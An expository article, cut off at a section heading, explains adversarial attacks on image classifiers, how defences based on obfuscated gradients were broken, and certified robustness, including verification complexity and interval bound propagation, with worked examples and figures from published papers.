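# Certified robustness of image classifiers, and the problem of certifying against rectangular occlusions

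## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and defences that failed

An image classifier is a program that gives a digital picture one label from a fixed list, such as a list of digits, traffic signs or animals. Nearly all are now neural networks trained on labelled pictures. In 2013 researchers reported that someone with access to such a network can often make it mislabel a picture by changing the picture too faintly for a person to notice. Researchers then proposed dozens of defences, mostly supporting them by showing that known attacks failed, but others broke most of these defences with attacks designed for the purpose. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to replace this kind of evidence with a certificate, a proof that no alteration within a stated set can change the classifier's label for a given picture. The set might contain every faint change to the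 whole picture, or every way of covering one rectangle of it.

### Images, networks and scores

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. These numbers form a vector $x$ in $[0,1]^n$, where $n$ is width times height times the number of colour channels. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers often give the size of a change as a fraction such as 8/255.

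Most of the experiments use one of four public datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Usual input size | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| GTSRB (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark) | Colour photographs of traffic signs | Originals vary; often resized to 32 × 32 | 3,072 at that size | 43 |
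| ImageNet | Colour photographs of objects and animals | Originals vary; often cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 at that size | 1,000 |

MNIST is much the easiest of these, and a good result there is weak evidence about ImageNet.

A simple network passes the vector through a series of layers. Starting from $h^{(0)} = x$, layer $k$ computes

$$h^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}\right).$$

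The matrix $W^{(k)}$ holds the layer's weights and the vector $b^{(k)}$ holds its biases, both of which are set by training. The ReLU ("rectified linear unit") replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0)$. The entries of $h^{(k)}$ are the layer's neurons. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image work, fits the same formula, with a matrix that repeats one small block of weights at every position in the image.

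The last layer has no ReLU. It produces a vector $z$ with one score per class (the literature calls these scores logits), and the classifier answers with the class that has the highest score. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the margin is

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x).$$

If the scores are 4.1, 2.6 and −0.3 and the first class is correct, the margin is 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5. The classifier is wrong when the margin is negative, so an attack is a search for an allowed image with a negative margin.

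### Adversarial examples and the distance between images

An adversarial example is an image that is close to a correctly classified image and still shows a person the same thing, but gets a different label from the network. In one experiment in *Evasion Attacks* (2026), an MNIST network correctly labelled a handwritten 7 with confidence 0.9986. After a change of at most 0.15 to any pixel, it labelled the image a 1 with confidence 0.7069.

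"Close" needs a measure, and the field uses three:

- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the vector.
- The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L0 distance is a count of how many numbers changed, by whatever amount. (Some authors count pixels instead, so that a colour pixel counts once.)

If a four-pixel greyscale image changes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), every pixel moves by 0.1. The L-infinity distance is 0.1, the L2 distance is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.01} = 0.2$, and the L0 distance is 4. If the image changes to (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) instead, only one pixel darkens, so the L-infinity and L2 distances are both 0.8 and the L0 distance is 1. Faint noise over a whole image is small in L-infinity and large in L0, while a sticker is large in L-infinity and small in L0, so a defence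 against the noise may not work against the sticker.

The perturbation set is the set of all altered versions of an image that the attacker is allowed to produce. The most common choice is the L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the set of images in which no pixel value has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255, about 0.031.

Such small changes can matter because they add up over many pixels. Suppose the margin were a linear function, $w \cdot x + b$. The attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With MNIST's 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the margin falls by about 3.9, enough to make the margin of 1.5 in the example above negative. A network with ReLUs is only piecewise linear, so the best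 direction changes as the image changes, and the attacker has to search for it.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works on the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, the quantity that training minimises, which is high when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct class $y$ a low score relative to the others. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss changes as that pixel changes, and the software that trains networks computes it cheaply. From a random point in the perturbation set, the attacker repeats

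$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

Each pixel moves by a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the perturbation set. For an L-infinity ball, it clips every pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a pixel that began at 0.50 can reach 0.53 in three steps, and the projection cancels a fourth upward step. The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step, usually of the full size $\varepsilon$.

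Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same search as a defence. Their version of adversarial training looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right],$$

where $S(x)$ is the perturbation set around $x$ and the expectation is an average over labelled images. In practice each training step has two halves. PGD turns the current batch of images into adversarial ones, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to classify those altered images under their original labels.

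In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", an ordinary MNIST network classified 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% after FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, adversarial training gave 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack, while ordinary training of the same network gave 95.2% on clean images. Training on FGSM images at large $\varepsilon$ gave no robustness to PGD, because the network overfitted to the narrow range of images that one step produces. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

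These numbers are old, but adversarial training has improved slowly. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best robust accuracy among methods that use no extra data has risen by about one percentage point a year since 2018. It also reports that adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy by more than ten points.

### Why a failed attack proves little

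The 89.3% for MNIST is the last of four measurements on the same unchanged network. Its accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, 91.8% under PGD with 100 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps from 20 different starting points. Each of these empirical robust accuracies is an upper bound on the accuracy under the worst attack in the set. The measurements do not show how far the true value lies below 89.3%.

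Mądry and colleagues argued that the gap between the loss PGD reaches and the worst possible loss was small. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. This was fairly good evidence about their own network, and adversarial training has held up better than almost any other proposed defence. But the argument depends on gradients that guide the attack towards higher loss, and a defender can make the gradients useless to an attacker without making the classifier any safer.

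In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defence, but none had a proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the perturbation limits specified for each defence. The two defences they did not break were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related method.

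Gradients misled the original evaluators in three ways:

- **Shattered gradients.** Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value by a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour described above. But a step function is flat almost everywhere, and its gradient tells an attacker nothing. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as designed in the forward direction and substituted a smooth ramp for the steps when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong and good enough.
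- **Stochastic gradients.** Another defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw is of little use against the next draw. The remedy is to average the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** PixelDefend first "purified" the image with a generative model, in a long loop of computation. Gradients through so deep a computation shrink to nothing or blow up. Since the purified image is close to the input, the attackers skipped the loop in the backward direction and treated it as if it returned its input unchanged.

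The table gives the same study's figures for accuracy under attack. "Before" is the accuracy the defence's own authors reported, or that their attack produced.

| Defence | Dataset | Before | After the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
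| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The second row is the most instructive. Adversarial training without the encoding did better than 30% at the same radius, so the encoding made the network less robust. The encoding also weakened the attack used to generate the training images, so the network learned to resist only that weak attack.

Some of this was visible in the original papers. An attacker who knows the weights can do everything that an outsider can, so a white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one. Yet images made on a different network had cut the adversarially trained thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, while the original paper's white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, and an attack that stays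 below 100% success even with no limit on the changes. A defence can pass all of these checks and still be weak, because showing that it is robust means ruling out every possible attack.

They therefore asked anyone who proposes a defence to try an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is fixed and with full knowledge of it. Evaluators still omit this step. The MNIST study with the misread 7 also tested a simple defence, rounding the pixel values to fewer levels, and found that accuracy on a batch of PGD images rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. This test used existing images, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can make new ones. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated this kind of rounding, called bit-depth reduction, in 2018. The review of defences in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also lists ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded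 and thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

### Two later cases

Evaluation improved after 2020 as AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, became the usual test. A defence that does well against it looks more credible than one tested with plain PGD, but designers can still, intentionally or not, produce a defence that passes AutoAttack without being robust.

A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combined predictions from several layers of a network, computed on noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. It kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) replaced its unusual rule for combining predictions with a plain average, which made the model easier to attack. They attacked this version, averaging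 over the randomness, and then tested the resulting images on the original defence. Its accuracy fell to 11% on a sample of 100 test images.

The first version of the attack on multi-resolution self-ensembles had a bug, found by Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. That version put the defence's accuracy near zero on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% when the attack keeps to the limit, and the corrected version of the attack gives about 14%. The defence's accuracy is still far below the 48% first claimed for that dataset. But an empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound only if the attack stays inside the perturbation set, and a bug in the attack code can break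 that condition.

The more recent case is a method that Wang and colleagues proposed to avoid the loss in clean accuracy. It adds a "dummy" class for each of a network's $K$ real classes. Training steers clean images mainly towards the real class and adversarial images mainly towards its dummy. When the network predicts a dummy class, a final step outside the network converts it to the corresponding real class. On CIFAR-10, one version had a clean accuracy of 88.81% and an accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

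Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, traced much of that figure to the attack's objective. AutoAttack tries to make the ordinary margin negative, and the easiest way to do so is to raise the dummy score. Say the correct class scores 2, its dummy 5 and the best wrong class 3. The ordinary margin is 2 − 5 = −3, which looks like success, but the final step turns the dummy back into the correct label. A real error requires

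$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0,$$

and here the left side is 5 − 3 = 2. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that pushes down the correct class and its dummy together, with more weight on whichever is currently higher. In 100 steps it cut accuracy from 58.61% to 32.01%, and a version with 1,000 steps reached 29.52%; AutoAttack had used 4,900. A second version of the defence, built on a different form of adversarial training, lost less, from 50.18% to 39.83%.

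Wang and colleagues had also seen an advantage in placing the translation step outside the network's own computation, where an attacker's gradients do not reach. This gives no protection in the white-box setting, because the attacker can include the step in the objective. The 29.52% figure comes from only one attack, and a better attack could lower it further.

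## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate proves that no perturbation in a given set changes the classifier's prediction for a particular image. A failed attack does not prove this, because a perturbation that the attack didn't try might still change the prediction.

Write $F(x)$ for the class that the classifier predicts for an image $x$, and $S(x)$ for the perturbation set. A certificate for $x$ is a proof that

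$$\forall x' \in S(x): \quad F(x') = F(x).$$

The proof covers one image, one classifier and one perturbation set. If any of these changes, for example because the network is retrained, the proof no longer applies.

The same condition can be put in terms of scores. Let $c = F(x)$ be the predicted class. Leaving ties aside, the classifier keeps its answer on $x'$ exactly when the score of $c$ is above every other score, so the certificate amounts to

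$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} \; \min_{i \neq c} \left( z_c(x') - z_i(x') \right) > 0.$$

If this minimum is positive, no allowed image has a negative margin. The converse also holds when $S(x)$ is finite, or closed and bounded like an L-infinity ball, because the scores vary continuously and the set then contains the worst image. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of certification methods, splits the problem by rival class, which gives nine minimisations for a ten-class dataset.

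The minimum of a linear margin is easy to compute. The earlier example had a margin of 1.5 and 784 weights whose absolute values average 0.05 and so sum to 39.2. Changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $39.2\,\varepsilon$, so the prediction cannot change if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.038.

Some perturbation sets are small enough that every perturbation can be checked individually. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) does this for shifts of the image and for occluding squares, whose position and size take whole-number values. Checking every case does not work for rotation. Even if the classifier is right at 30° and at 30.00009°, one of the infinitely many angles in between might fool it.

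### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Suppose a classifier labels 92 of 100 test images correctly. A researcher runs an attack and a verifier (a program that tries to produce certificates) on those 92, with these results:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 8 |
| Correct, but the attack finds an error | 25 |
| Correct, and the verifier produces a certificate | 60 |
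| Correct, and neither program succeeds | 7 |

The clean accuracy is 92%, the empirical robust accuracy is 60 + 7 = 67%, and the certified accuracy is 60%. The accuracy under the worst possible attack is from 60% to 67%, because each of the seven unsettled images may be vulnerable in a way the attack missed or robust in a way the verifier could not prove. A better attack or verifier can only narrow this range, the attack by lowering the upper bound and the verifier by raising the lower one.

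These bounds are exact for the 100 images but only estimates for others. With a sample this small, the standard error of the 60% is about five percentage points.

### Soundness, completeness and chance

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a vulnerable input, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether an input is vulnerable. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that certifies no images is sound. A program that ran PGD and certified every image on which the attack failed would always return an answer, but it would be unsound.

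A proof of soundness usually covers the algorithm on paper, and software that rounds its arithmetic can still give wrong results. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete verifier that can write out its proof step by step for a separate program to check. So far this works with only some of the tool's features.

Certificates can also be probabilistic. In the definition that Li and colleagues use, a deterministic verifier always rejects a vulnerable input, while a probabilistic one rejects it with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ might be 0.001. The randomness comes from sampling inside the verifier. $\alpha$ limits the chance that a vulnerable input is certified, not the share of alterations that succeed, which is zero if the certificate is correct. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a verifier run on 10,000 vulnerable images would issue at most ten false certificates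 on average. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier built from many noisy copies of the input, gives guarantees of this kind.

It also matters whether the researcher is verifying a given network or building a classifier that is easy to certify. Li and colleagues report that on ordinary networks, verifiers tend either to run for a very long time or to return useless bounds. Robust training therefore adjusts the weights so that a particular verifier succeeds more often. A certified accuracy of 60% then depends on both the network and the verifier, and a low certified accuracy is weak evidence that a network is fragile. Li and colleagues found that most incomplete verifiers cannot certify high robustness for adversarially trained networks, although complete verifiers can if the models are small enough.

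Other designs put a network inside a larger procedure that blanks out parts of the image or takes a vote over the network's predictions on altered copies. The certificate then covers the whole procedure, and the network on its own may be as easy to fool as before.

### Why exact verification is hard

If we fix whether each ReLU in a network is on (its input is positive) or off, the whole network becomes linear. Finding the smallest margin over an L-infinity ball then takes one linear program per rival class, and computers solve linear programs quickly. But a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ on/off patterns.

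In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which gives $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations. The algorithm avoided checking them all by fixing a ReLU as active or inactive only when necessary, and in practice it could ignore many of the ReLUs. Katz and colleagues also argued that no algorithm is likely to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete.

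A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is also NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it, so a fast method for this one would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three terms to be true. A term is a variable or its negation. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, with one network input per variable. The network then needs three parts:

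- For "not $q$", it computes $1 - q$.
- For a clause with terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$, it computes $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$. This is 0 if all three are false and exactly 1 otherwise, however many are true.
- For the whole formula with $n$ clauses, it adds up the values of $y$. The sum reaches $n$ only if every clause holds.

Asking whether any input makes the last value equal $n$ is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

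The construction needs inputs of exactly 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values in between. Katz and colleagues added a check that requires $\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon - q) + \mathrm{ReLU}(q - 1 + \epsilon)$ to lie between 0 and a small number $\epsilon$. This check does not work because, as Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, $q = 2\epsilon$ gives 0 and passes. Their replacement, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - q) + \mathrm{ReLU}(q - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$, is zero only when $q$ is 0 or 1.

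In the other half of the proof, Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the short proof of a "yes" answer, without showing that its numbers could be written briefly. Sälzer and Lange repaired this too, by using the on/off pattern of the ReLUs instead. The pattern takes one bit per ReLU, and a linear program can check it. Verification is therefore fast if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

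Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. A certificate establishes that none exists, and deciding that is coNP-complete. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, shows that L-infinity robustness of a ReLU network is in coNP, by an argument that fails for L2 balls because their constraints are not linear. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, over any full-dimensional region with flat faces. This result applies to L-infinity robustness because an L-infinity ball is such a region and the margin between two classes is a single output. In practice, an adversarial example is quick to check, while a proof of robustness may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

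All of this concerns the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to verify. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove the difficulty in general, so the hard cases do not all depend on exact coincidences among the weights. The proof turns a formula with $m$ clauses into a network whose largest output is either at least $m/60$ above a threshold or at least $m/60$ below it. The total effect of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2^{-11}$ on every weight and bias also grows with $m$, but it is smaller, so the largest output stays on the same side of the threshold with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$. If a sound and complete verifier were fast on average over the noise for every starting network, randomized algorithms could therefore solve NP-complete problems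 quickly, which few people expect. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### What a relaxation gives up

The usual way out is a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every value the network can take. A small example shows the cost. Let a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 have the margin

$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

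The margin is 1.5 minus the outputs of the two neurons, which equals $1.5 - |x|$. Its true minimum is 0.5, so the prediction is safe. A verifier that records only that each neuron lies between 0 and 1 computes a lower bound of $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$, because its relaxation includes the case where both neurons equal 1, which no input produces. The verifier therefore cannot certify the input, but it has not found an adversarial example either.

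A relaxation gives up completeness for speed but remains sound. The verifier can recover some precision by splitting the problem into cases. The second neuron is zero for $x \geq 0$ and the first is zero for $x \leq 0$, and in both cases the bound rises to 0.5. Repeated splitting, called branch and bound, can restore completeness, but the number of cases may grow exponentially.

There is also a limit on how tight a fast relaxation can be. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee, for every network, to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius within which the prediction is stable. A relaxation may still be tight on some networks, and robust training is meant to produce such networks.

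### Stable predictions and correct ones

The share of images with certificates should never be the only measure of a classifier's quality. A classifier that labels every image "3" is useless, but it has a certificate for every image and every perturbation set because its prediction never changes. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy is 10%, because certified accuracy counts an image only if the classifier also labels it correctly.

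Researchers can discard stable mistakes in tests because they know the correct class. When the classifier is in use, nobody knows the correct class, so a certificate can concern only the predicted one. In the example with 100 images, the verifier might well have certified three of the eight that the classifier got wrong, and a user could not tell those three certificates from the other sixty.

A harder problem arises when the perturbation set contains images whose true class is different, because the certificate then guarantees that the label won't change when it should. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). At that radius, a black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one can fall from 1 to 0.6,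 which leaves little contrast.

For each test digit, they searched the training set for the nearest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide an alteration within the radius. They also made some alterations by hand. Then they asked people to label the results, and counted an alteration as successful if more than 70% agreed on a new label.

| Alterations at radius 0.4 | People agreed on a new label | Classifier agreed with people |
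|---|---|---|
| Automated | 37% | 60% |
| Made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The classifier kept its old label on nearly all of these images, as the certificates guaranteed, and so misclassified them. At radius 0.3, the alterations changed people's labels less often, in 21% of the automated cases and 26% of the handmade ones. The problem arises at large radii. At the usual radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, few people would expect an alteration to make a cat look like a dog.

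At a radius of 0.5 the conflict is logically unavoidable, because every MNIST image can be turned into the same uniform grey image, with all pixels at 0.5. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so every image with a certificate must have that label too. A classifier certified on every MNIST image must therefore give them all the same label, as the constant classifier does. In general, two images with different predicted classes can both have certificates only if their perturbation sets do not overlap.

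A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is, in general, as hard as solving the classification task itself. With a perfect distance, every image would be closer to images of its own class than to any image of another class, so giving each image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would never fail.

### Images altered before the certificate

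Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images. In deployment, an attacker may alter an image before the verifier receives it. The verifier then checks $S(\hat{x})$, the set of images that can be produced by altering the received image $\hat{x}$ again. A certificate for $\hat{x}$ proves that its label stays the same under these further alterations, which may not be what the user wants to know.

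In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) use an argument they credit to Yatsura and colleagues. If the original image $x$ is in $S(\hat{x})$, the certificate covers it too, so $F(\hat{x}) = F(x)$ and the attack has not changed the label. This requires that a second allowed alteration could undo whatever the attacker did.

L-infinity balls meet the condition because the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the same in both directions. Rectangular occlusions with arbitrary content also meet it, since a second rectangle in the same place can restore the original pixels. A rectangle of a single colour generally cannot restore them, so the argument fails for uniform occlusions.

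Even when an image is certified, its label is guaranteed to be correct only under two conditions that the verifier cannot check. First, the attacker must have stayed within the perturbation set. An image altered by more than $\varepsilon$ may lie far enough inside a wrong class to receive a valid certificate for that class. Second, the classifier must have labelled the original image correctly, since otherwise the certified label is the same wrong one.

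A certificate for the clean image does not guarantee one for its altered versions. Suppose one pixel decides the label and the classifier switches class at 0.60. A clean value of 0.50 has a certificate for $\varepsilon = 0.08$, because the allowed values run only from 0.42 to 0.58. If the attacker moves the pixel to 0.58, the label stays the same, but the verifier cannot certify the altered image, because its range of 0.50 to 0.66 includes the switch. For L-infinity changes, robustness of the clean image at twice the radius would prevent this.

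Ordinary certified accuracy is a lower bound on how often the classifier will label an image correctly under attack, but not on how often an attacked image will receive a certificate. For the latter, Zhou and colleagues report round-trip certified accuracy, which counts a correctly classified clean image only if the defence can guarantee certificates for the image and all its altered versions.

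## Interval bounds and their linear refinements

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses a box, the useful relaxation that requires the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, and ends with a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is positive, the image is certified. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the bounds are usually too wide to certify anything unless the network was trained to keep them narrow. Linear bounds and case splitting recover much of the lost precision but need more computation.

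### Propagating a box

Suppose each entry $h_j$ of a layer's input lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. Write the centre of the box as $\mu = (l+u)/2$ and its radius as $r = (u-l)/2$. For an L-infinity ball, the centre is the image and every radius is $\varepsilon$, except where the limits of 0 and 1 cut an interval short. (Other boxes work too. If the pixels of one rectangle range from 0 to 1 and the rest stay fixed, the box describes an arbitrary-content occlusion at one position.)

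A linear layer computes $t = Wh + b$. The entry $t_i$ is largest when every $h_j$ with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every $h_j$ with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Each input then moves $t_i$ away from its central value by $|W_{ij}|\, r_j$, so the new centre and radius are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it turns the interval $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$, and the result is the box for the next layer.

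At the last layer, it pays to subtract the scores before taking limits. Let $w_i$ and $b_i$ be the weights and bias of class $i$, and let $\mu$ and $r$ describe the last hidden layer. The score of the correct class $y$ exceeds that of class $i$ by at least

$$\underline{m}_i = (w_y - w_i)\cdot\mu + b_y - b_i - |w_y - w_i|\cdot r.$$

The image is certified if $\underline{m}_i$, the lower bound on the score difference with rival class $i$, is positive for every rival class. Bounding the two scores separately would give a looser bound. A neuron that adds the same amount to both scores cannot affect their difference, but separate bounds assume its smallest contribution to one score and its largest to the other.

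The same kind of double counting happens inside the network, where this trick is not available. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The true maximum of $f$ is 2. When both neurons are on, $f = 2x_1$, and when only one is on, $f$ is either $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$. None of these exceeds 2. For the interval bound, the input has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1), and every weight has absolute value 1. Both sums therefore have centre 0 and radius 2, so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 2] and the upper bound on $f$ is 4.

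The excess arises because the box contains the point where both neuron outputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$, equal 2. No input reaches that point, since $h_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $h_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$. The excess remains without the ReLUs, because the sum is then $2x_1$ and the interval bound is still 4. If a classifier's margin were $3.5 - f$, its true minimum would be 1.5, but IBP would give a lower bound of −0.5 and fail to certify it.

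These errors compound in a deep network because each layer multiplies the radius by another matrix of absolute weights. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods for certification, cites earlier findings that the error grows exponentially with depth.

### Training on the bound

In 2018 two groups proposed to train the network on the bound itself: Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, with a system called DiffAI, and Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. The limits $\underline{m}_i$ depend on the weights through sums, products and absolute values, so the usual software can compute their gradients. Training then minimises a verified loss such as

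$$L_{\mathrm{ver}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} \exp(-\underline{m}_i)\Big).$$

Unlike the loss in adversarial training, this is never lower than the true worst-case loss over the perturbation set.

A variant of the toy network shows how this tightens a loose bound. Give $x_2$ an adjustable weight $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$f_a(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + a x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - a x_2).$$

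The true maximum is 2 for every $a$, but the interval bound is $2(1 + a)$. Training that lowers the bound therefore shrinks $a$, and at $a = 0$ the bound is exact. The network is then $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, which ignores $x_2$, and its output at the input (0, 1) has dropped from the original 1 to 0. If $x_2$ helped to tell two classes apart, clean accuracy falls without any improvement in the true maximum of $f$.

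IBP training greatly reduces the clean accuracy of real networks. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, a seven-layer convolutional network reached 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, but only 67.49% after IBP training at a radius of 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255. Training on the interval bound also tends to switch neurons off permanently, since a neuron that is always off adds nothing to the interval radius. This reduces the network's capacity.

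Training is also delicate because an untrained network's bounds are enormous at the full radius. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised $\varepsilon$ gradually from 0 while shifting the weight in the loss from clean images to the verified bound. This originally took hundreds of passes through the training data, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Better initial weights and an added regularisation term later shortened the schedule.

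### What intervals can certify in principle

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds, on every box in the region, match the function's true range to within the tolerance. So whenever a continuous robust classifier with some margin exists, there is also a robust network that interval analysis can certify. The theorem does not provide a practical way to find this network, and the one constructed in the proof is far too large to use.

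Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved two negative results in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021). For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness statement about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which says that a suitable network exists for each task, because here the robustness statement is chosen after the network. The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, separated by a distance of 2, that no such network can classify with interval certificates at that radius, even though the balls around the points do not overlap.

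I would not infer much about CIFAR-10 from either kind of theorem. Both leave open how large a network has to be and whether gradient descent would find it, and the loss of clean accuracy may well come from network size or training.

### Linear bounds and the triangle

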